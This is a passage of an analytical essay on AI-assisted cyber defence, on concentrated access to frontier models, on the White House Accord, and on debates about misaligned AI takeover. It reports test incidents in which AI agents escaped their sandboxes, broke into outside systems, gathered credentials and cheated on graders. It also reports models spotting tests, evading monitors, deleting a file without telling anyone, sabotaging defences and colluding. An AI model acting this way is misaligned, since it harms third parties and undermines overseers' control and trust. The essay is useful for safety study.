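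Large companies had other advantages. Organizations spent the first two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and a school district has no one to do that. Several launch partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could help them compete with companies that lack it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in Anthropic or agreed to. Any sensible list of companies with widely used software would include these four, but a public agency choosing them would normally have to disclose such a connection and explain its choice.

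### What concentration makes easier

Sandberg found that bans work best where there is a single point of decision and enforcement. A company with the only copy of a model comes close to this. Anthropic could withhold Mythos Preview without a treaty or a new law, and it quadrupled the number of organizations with access in eight weeks. Within a week of the launch, the chair of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest US banks about the model. If a dozen developers had published similar models that week, nobody could have given defenders a head start.

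Governments also have fewer parties to deal with. The reactor program had to negotiate over more than 100 reactors and isotope plants, often in foreign countries, whereas President Trump could fit the leaders of the main American AI companies around one table. But he has not used this position to gain much power over them. Under an order he issued in June, developers can voluntarily give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but the government cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The United States has something close to the single point of decision that Sandberg describes, but it lacks the enforcement.

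Concentration is less helpful for inventing defenses because, as Sandberg notes, an idea needs only one willing funder. Suppose each funder has a 10 percent chance of backing an unfashionable idea. The chance that at least one backs it is 27 percent with three funders and 88 percent with 20.

The same arithmetic applies to recklessness. If each developer has a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, 20 developers are much more dangerous than three. Ideally, then, many organizations would help decide what the most dangerous models are used to protect, but only a few would hold them. Anthropic's August changes make this easier to arrange. A health ministry or a foundation could pay to have Mythos scan the software that runs its country's clinics and receive only the patches, without getting a copy of the model. Anthropic currently decides which of these services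 to approve.

### Who pays for repairs that nobody will buy

Banks will pay to protect their own systems, and cloud companies to protect their customers. Buyers are harder to find for repairs to a free program that a volunteer maintains and thousands of companies use, or to a town's water control system. Reactor conversion and epidemic vaccines had the same problem, and governments and foundations paid for most of both.

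Anthropic has covered some of the gap. In addition to the $100 million in credits, it donated $4 million to organizations that support open-source software, and in August it announced another $35 million in credits for patching and securing such software. These are substantial gifts that Anthropic had no legal duty to make, but they also introduce organizations to a product it sells. Once the credits ran out, Glasswing participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens to use Mythos Preview (a token is a word or part of one).

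At that price, a scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750. An engineer who earned $100 an hour and spent two weeks checking and repairing what the scan found would cost $8,000. Credits can help write a patch, but paying the person who reviews it takes money, such as the $4 million donation. If an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year, the donation would pay for 20 engineers for one year, which is just about enough to handle the 4,866 open reports in VulnCheck's count if each took only a day.

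BARDA's awards of public money for developing COVID-19 vaccines came to at least 100 times the value of Glasswing's initial credits. This comparison makes governments look somewhat more generous than they were, because vaccines need factories and large trials, while a patch costs almost nothing to copy. But much of the repair work in hospitals and utilities is physical or has to be done separately at each site, and credits for using a model do not cover equipment such as a new pump controller.

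Unlike credits or grants, a pull incentive pays for a result, whoever achieves it. A government could promise a fixed sum for every small water utility that replaces its unsupported equipment and passes an independent test. The utility could use Anthropic's model, a free one or no AI at all. The government would need to define the result carefully. If it paid for each flaw fixed, contractors would have a reason to look for trivial flaws, or even to create them. The donors behind the pneumococcal vaccine fund handled a similar problem by publishing in advance what a qualifying vaccine had to do.

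Governments can also pay for the tools. In August 2023, the Biden administration launched the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to protect important software with AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). DARPA ran the contest, and the finalists agreed to publish their systems as open-source software. Anyone can use and improve those systems without the developer's permission, although the best results still depend on running a good model inside them.

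Public programs are slower to start. Glasswing's launch partners were already using Mythos in March, and a legislature would probably still have been debating the budget when Kimi's parameters became public in November. Company credits therefore work well for the first few months, while public money is better for work that takes years. Anthropic seems to accept part of this. At the launch, it suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually be best placed to run such projects. But in December it was still running admissions itself, with the US government's help for the top tier.

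### When the center is the danger

All these arrangements depend on the organizations in the center being trustworthy, which is what Buterin wants to avoid.

The events of 2026 support his concern about mistakes at the center. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and accessed other people's systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a State Department spokesman said another Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The organizations that other defenders relied on had become a source of intrusions, much as anthrax had come out of the Army's own laboratories.

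However, giving the models to more developers would not have prevented these accidents, because more developers would be running tests and some would be less careful. Buterin's objection is stronger against the discretion a few companies now have over everyone else's defense. Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but only to Anthropic. A company could use the same power to punish a critic or favor an investor, though there is no evidence that Anthropic has done so.

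How much a developer's control over access matters depends on the defense. A hospital that has installed a patch keeps it even if it loses access to the developer's model the next day, but a hospital that relies on the model to watch its network every night can lose that protection at any time. The patch is closer to a vaccine and leaves the developer with less power. For defenses that need continued access, it would help to have an outside body that heard appeals and published the reasons for refusals.

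Concentration also leaves few people able to judge the risks independently. When METR assessed how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic decided which of the evidence readers could see. By contrast, the researchers who broke the encryption scheme SIKE did not need the designers' permission or private data. Warnings from a company's own staff may go no further than its executives. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

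### The White House Accord

The US government's main response so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. (His administration calls AI in general "super intelligence.") *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor then assesses it too. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

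Signing was voluntary and the accord creates no new legal requirements, although it says laws may eventually follow. Trump called it morally binding, and Basu says it formalizes the industry's self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The Biden administration had also relied on voluntary commitments in 2023.

The accord had no timetable until December 3, when a federal task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

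These dates make the accord easier to check, since on January 1 anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably apply. The companies also write the standards and choose the auditors, who report to the companies' own boards. Ordinary corporations pay their financial auditors too, but after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress created a separate board to inspect those auditors and punish violations. The accord has nothing comparable.

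The task force has been more demanding about incidents. The visa applications prompted its first action, and in October it told AI companies to report such behavior, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If companies comply, officials will at least learn about accidents that companies might have preferred to handle quietly. The Army's live anthrax shipments are a reason for modest expectations, since they happened even though American laboratories that held anthrax already had to register and accept federal inspections.

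None of the four layers covers which defenders get a model first, what they pay, or who repairs systems that no customer will pay to fix. A company could pass every audit and still give early access only to its largest customers. As a check on differential development, the accord therefore covers the developer's safety work but lets the developer decide how to distribute defenses.

### How far open-weight models limit the firms

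Open-weight developers limit how long this control can last. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro five months later. A researcher whom Anthropic turned down, or a Chinese phone maker that it would never admit, can now run a model about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. No company can take the model away from them, which is the kind of independence Buterin wants, but criminals have that independence too.

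Free models also limit how badly a company can treat defenders. If Anthropic charged too much or rejected too many applicants, some would switch. But switching is most practical for organizations with the staff and hardware to run a large model themselves. A small utility would still get its AI through a cloud provider or a security company, several of which belong to Glasswing. The leading developers also keep control of their newest models, which anyone preparing for the next kind of attack needs. In Toner's terms, the firms can control access to the frontier for as long as they stay ahead, but they can control access to any fixed capability only for some months.

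Few companies develop open-weight models, either. Moonshot alone decided when to publish Kimi's parameters and which hacking data to remove beforehand. Neither Moonshot nor Amazon, which also publishes open-weight models, has signed the White House Accord. The Accord's auditors will examine the companies that usually reach a dangerous capability first, but they will have no authority over the later release that lets anyone download a model with that capability.

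## What changes when the threat is the AI itself?

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might plan against its opponents, whereas a virus can evolve but not plan. It might also build its opponents' defenses, while a burglar does not usually design the bank's alarm system. Toner leaves AI takeover out of her argument because people have no experience of adapting to an opponent like a misaligned AI.

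This objection combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that an AI can anticipate defenses. Human attackers do this too, and good encryption still works against them because knowing the method does not reveal the key. But an AI that recognizes when people are testing it could behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

The AI may also help write the defenses against it. It could leave a flaw in a security program, or do mediocre work on a project that would have stopped it. The closest precedent is the 2001 anthrax letters, which the FBI concluded an Army anthrax researcher had sent. But he was one employee among many, while copies of a single model can write most of a company's code.

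Finally, the most capable AI may outmatch anything people build with weaker ones. Project Glasswing gave defenders a better model than attackers had, but if the frontier model is the attacker, defenders will have worse tools than it does.

If AI can anticipate defenses but not sabotage them, developers need tests that it cannot recognize. If it may also sabotage defenses, people need a way to check its work that is outside its control. But if the strongest AI can defeat every defense built with weaker ones, safety depends on what that AI is trying to do.

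### Buterin and the authors of AI 2027

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the following years. In one of its two endings, OpenBrain, a fictional American company racing against China, trusts an AI that only appears to be aligned. By 2030 that AI controls the economy and kills nearly everyone with drones and engineered diseases. Buterin replied that July, and Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

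Buterin expects slower progress than the scenario describes, but he accepts its speed for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay about where they are now. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest should be able to install air filters and sensors in buildings.

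He estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection and quarantine by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold, just enough to stop a measles outbreak from growing. He gives the likely range as 10- to 20-fold, and at the low end each measles case would still infect 1.8 other people. But he does not think the defense has to be perfect, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

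Buterin is also optimistic about software security. Attackers may find many flaws at first, but he expects that developers will eventually run the same kind of AI on their code before releasing it. If a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI cannot write secure code, he says, people should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes. To protect people from manipulation, he wants them to have a loyal AI on their own devices that is only slightly weaker than the one trying to persuade them. Politicians, officials and programmers would need it first.

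These defenses work only if the leading AI does not already run every country's physical security, cannot hack all the defenses at once, and does not persuade people that they need no defense.

Kokotajlo concedes that careful preparation could foil a bioweapons attack, that real events would be messier than his story, and that more time would help defenders. He also agrees that building one dominant AI is not the only option. But he thinks the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be aligned, even if the world can tolerate some weaker ones that are not. He notes that society deals with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armor would not be feasible.

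His main disagreement is about who would build the defenses. In his scenario, OpenBrain's AI helps the company absorb its rivals or drive them out of business. Nearly all advanced technology then comes from misaligned AIs, which can neglect or weaken the defenses that would stop them. Even a country that survives the first attack would face an army of robots built by the world's largest economies, and a secure power grid would not defeat it.

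In the comments, the researcher Tom Davidson suggested a way to catch such sabotage. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. It would be suspicious if the experts found a great idea that the AI had missed. Kokotajlo doubted that the company would agree on what the omission meant. The AI could fund impressive projects, leave out the ones that mattered, and look merely mistaken. The test would also get weaker as the AI surpassed the experts, because they could not list ideas that only the AI could think of.

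They also disagreed about how far behind a trustworthy rival could be. Kokotajlo thought six months was probably too far, and would feel better if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But he expected that the extra work of aligning a model would delay a careful company by more than that. Davidson replied that a takeover would probably require years of physical construction, so six months might not matter much.

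Having several developers would help less if their AIs all went wrong. Abram Demski, another commenter, pointed out that companies train their models with similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned AIs might cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson thought one of them might do better by exposing the others, since people can offer deals that courts will enforce. Finnveden favored trying this but did not expect it to reliably prevent a takeover.

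Buterin himself writes that defense is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". He and Kokotajlo therefore largely agree about what would happen if nobody could keep up with a misaligned AI, but they disagree about whether a trustworthy AI of nearly equal strength will exist elsewhere. Buterin wants governments to make that more likely by supporting open models and public AI projects, and he thinks the American race to beat China makes it less likely. Kokotajlo expects power to concentrate and wants international coordination to govern AI development.

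Open-weight models now trail the frontier by about three to seven months, so some are close to the three-month lag Kokotajlo had in mind. That supports Buterin's case on capability but does not show that any of those models would be a trustworthy defender.

### The July 2026 break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face gives some evidence about all three claims. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its models had carried out the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks, and got around controls that should have isolated them from each other and from the internet.

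The agents were trying to pass the test, and OpenAI found no hidden plan to take over anything. The agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the break-in. Most of the agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra effort could not improve their scores.

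Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating. OpenAI's later account contradicts this for at least some of them. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and another put aside its objections after a third told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

These agents wrongly predicted how people would judge them. That is weak evidence that an AI can outwit its overseers, but some of the agents also stopped their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. People who worry about loss of control have long expected this, since access helps with almost any goal, and these agents did it when their only goal was a test score.

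OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later repeated this kind of test with ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had turned them on for this test. An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks earlier, but its warning did not reach the people who later handled the problem. OpenAI could have prevented the incident with tools it already had. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, independently investigated the models' behavior.

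Hugging Face's experience as the victim gives Buterin's argument some support. The company disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. In a statement reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it said it had detected and analyzed the attack largely with its own AI. The defender's weaker model was therefore useful against a stronger one. But the intruders had reached internal data and passwords by the time they were detected. An AI looking for test answers is also an easier opponent than one trying to disable its target.

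Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into three organizations during tests. Anthropic reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

### Whether a test can reveal what a model will do

Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it access. The three models responded differently when they reached real computers. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that its target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself it was still in a simulation, partly because it found the date, 2026, implausible. A newer research model concluded its target was real and stopped. Anthropic saw no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own, and it warns against drawing firm conclusions from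 three cases.

People usually worry that a model will recognize a test and behave better than it would in reality. Mythos 5 instead mistook real surroundings for simulated ones and caused real harm as a result. In both cases, the model's behavior depends on whether it classifies its surroundings as real, which testers can influence but not fully control.

The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested and was better at evading monitors in some tests. Good results are less reassuring when a model recognizes a test, though this does not prove that the model is hiding anything.

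Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute measured how often the model attacked off-limits targets. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a higher rate than for two earlier OpenAI models. The institute simulated every action and turned off the filters that normally block such attacks, so the result describes what the model attempts rather than what users would see.

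Models also cheat on ordinary work. The security startup Gray Swan tests agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report doing so.

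Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports cheating rates of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, according to Faisal. These large differences suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating. But a low rate on ordinary tasks is limited evidence about rare, serious misbehavior, particularly if a model can tell it is being tested.

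The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most. This is a problem for Buterin's plan, because these are the models people could most easily run for their own defense. Someone who distrusts OpenAI can switch to a model that no company controls, but it may cheat more often. InternetUA also cites an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

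Cheating also distorts tests of ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut can appear to have solved a hard problem, so defenders may misjudge what they are preparing for.

### When the AI writes the defenses

Anthropic already relies on Claude for much of the work needed to keep Claude safe. The model wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026), which cites a securities filing. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

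The two figures show that an AI could have the opportunity for sabotage, which was hard to imagine when most code came from people. They don't show that Claude controls what Anthropic builds. Engineers still direct and review the work, even when Claude writes the code. The research estimate also relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. None of the 2026 incidents shows a model deliberately weakening a defense it had been asked to build.

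Review gets harder as the volume grows. If AI raises the number of changes an engineer must check each week from 100 to 1,000, and the time for review stays the same, each change gets a tenth as much of it. Another AI can help, but a second copy of the same model may overlook the same flaw, or ignore it for the same reason. A model from a different developer provides a more independent check, though Demski's point about similar training applies here too.

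### Alignment research as a safety technology

Alignment research, which tries to make an AI pursue the aims its developers intend, is AI's nearest counterpart to safety technologies such as the coded locks on nuclear weapons. But a lock makes a bomb more useful only to the commander who wants to prevent an unauthorized launch, whereas alignment makes an AI more useful to nearly everyone. Customers will pay for an agent that stays within its instructions and admits when it cannot finish a job.

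Alignment research can speed up both sales and development. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behavior, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, it was still holding off on its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment. Better alignment research would therefore let that run start sooner. Buterin supports alignment work except when it turns into improving an AI's capabilities.

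Safer models can do more total harm if people use them much more. Suppose a developer cuts its model's cheating rate from 8 percent to 0.8 percent, and customers respond by giving the model 20 times as many tasks. The model would cheat on twice as many tasks. For ordinary mistakes this may still be a good trade, since customers also get 20 times as much work done, but it is a worse one if a single mistake could be catastrophic.

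Alignment research can still be worth accelerating. If safe models take longer to build, careful companies fall behind careless ones, which is why Kokotajlo expects them to lose. Faster alignment methods reduce this delay, especially if developers publish them. But a method protects only against the models whose developers use it. A Windows patch protects a computer from every attacker who would have exploited the flaw it fixes, whereas aligning Claude doesn't protect anyone from another company's misaligned model.

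Some methods for improving AI behavior work surprisingly well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing temptation. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. Training on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits.

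The difference is like that between a vaccine against one strain and a vaccine against a whole family of viruses. Developers cannot foresee every situation, so they need training that carries over to new ones. But in December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The May results show that developers can do better than training for the test, but they come from older models and do not show that the improvement would hold in a far more capable one.

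OpenAI faces the same difficulty after the July incident. It now rewards its models for recognizing broken tasks, stopping safely and distrusting instructions from unauthorized agents. This training targets what went wrong in July, but OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may differ.

Success is also hard to verify. An inspector can measure how enriched a reactor's fuel is, but Barnett and Scher say nobody can reliably tell aligned AI from misaligned AI. They conclude that governments cannot currently write an international agreement that bans only misaligned AI. They also doubt that defensive acceleration can cover every dangerous field, and say it would work only if alignment turned out to be fairly easy.

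### Defenses that work whoever attacks

Threat-agnostic defenses such as memory-safe languages and clean indoor air still work when the attacker is an AI. DNA screening does too, because companies that screen orders refuse to make dangerous sequences whether a terrorist or an AI placed the order.

Ordinary security, which does not require a theory of AI alignment, would have prevented some of the 2026 break-ins. Anthropic says its models got into the three organizations with basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords.

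Careful design is not always enough, however. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both Astra models broke through a simulated company network that had passed a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same help from them, but developers cannot count on those safeguards if the model itself is the adversary. The result suggests that software does not yet favor defenders, though it does not refute Buterin's view that it eventually will, because the network was not built from the nearly flawless code he imagines.

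Security tools can also become targets. One of the three organizations in Anthropic's report was a security company, and Mythos 5 got in through the company's automatic malware scanner. Buterin similarly warns that a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. He prefers defenses that make potential victims harder to harm over defenses that hunt for attackers.

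Defenders could ask an AI for proofs instead of trusting it. A small program can check a mathematical proof that software lacks a certain flaw, no matter who wrote the proof. In a comment on Buterin's essay, Thane Ruthenis objected that a superintelligence would exploit bugs in the checker or people's misunderstanding of what the proof covers. A small checker that many people have examined reduces the risk from bugs. Misunderstanding is harder to eliminate because people have to state correctly what they want the software to do, and Buterin accepts that some flaws will persist for this reason.

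None of these defenses helps much if people give an AI the access it needs. An AI that runs a hospital's network doesn't have to break into it. DNA screening may stop a dangerous order, but not if the AI that placed it also runs the screening software and nobody checks its decisions. An AI could also earn money legally, hire people and persuade officials that its rivals are the real danger. Buterin's loyal personal AI is meant to counter persuasion, but people would need to have it before the persuasion started. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Barnett and Scher work, doubted that defensive AI stays ahead in practice. He asked why nobody had already built one to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

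### Carlsmith's case for restraint

In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but does not write on its behalf, argues for "capability restraint", or slowing or steering AI development when safety requires it. He says developers need enough time at every stage to make sure that the next, stronger systems will not escape human control. Having AIs do the alignment research can shorten that time but not eliminate it. If people can survive only by slowing down, he argues, a plan that rules out slowing down would lead to their deaths.

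Carlsmith wants governments to be able to slow AI down, even if they do not yet decide to. Buterin's proposed emergency cut in computing power is a similar precaution. Carlsmith would prefer that developers show at each level of capability that the next step is safe, rather than that everyone pause once for a long time and then resume racing.

A country may have reason to race only if its rival is racing, though many people assume that rivals will race no matter what. Suppose, using Carlsmith's numbers, that a country thinks the risk of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and only 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country has a reason to rush too. But if the rival is going slowly, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent.

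Whether that is worth it depends on how much the country wants to win. Suppose it values survival under its own leadership at 100, survival with shared leadership at 75, survival under its rival at 50, and extinction at zero. Its expected value is 67.5 if both countries go slowly and 50 if it rushes alone. It would still rush if it valued shared leadership at less than about 56, barely more than survival under its rival. Carlsmith accepts that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may race whatever others do.

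Delaying superintelligence also has drawbacks, because a safe one might cure diseases and reduce other dangers. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1 percent. Even if superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily achieve that. He is less sure about decades, and criticizes advocates who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety.

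Restraint is possible for a while because few companies can make the best chips and frontier training needs enormous numbers of them. But better algorithms keep reducing the number a developer needs. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power required for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developers paused, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. It might take longer if research slowed during the pause, or less time if AI accelerated research. Carlsmith concludes that an international agreement could probably hold for a few years, while Barnett and Scher's proposed halt might need to last for decades.

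Even under a cooperative agreement, governments would have trouble deciding when to let development continue. A national regulator can examine a company's secrets without giving them to its competitors. An international body would need staff whom both the United States and China trusted, but each government would expect some of them to pass its methods to the other. Sharing the methods openly would solve that problem, but it would remove the leader's advantage and help any secret project catch up.

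Restraint can also backfire. Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian governments, or a clumsy policy might turn the public against safety measures. Carlsmith worries most that enforcing a worldwide limit would put AI development under one project or one dominant military power, a concentration of power that Buterin considers dangerous in itself. Carlsmith still supports a serious effort to make restraint possible, but he disagrees with advocates who would largely give up on technical safety research to campaign for it. A pause allows time for that research, but if nobody did any, the world would face the same systems when the pause ended.
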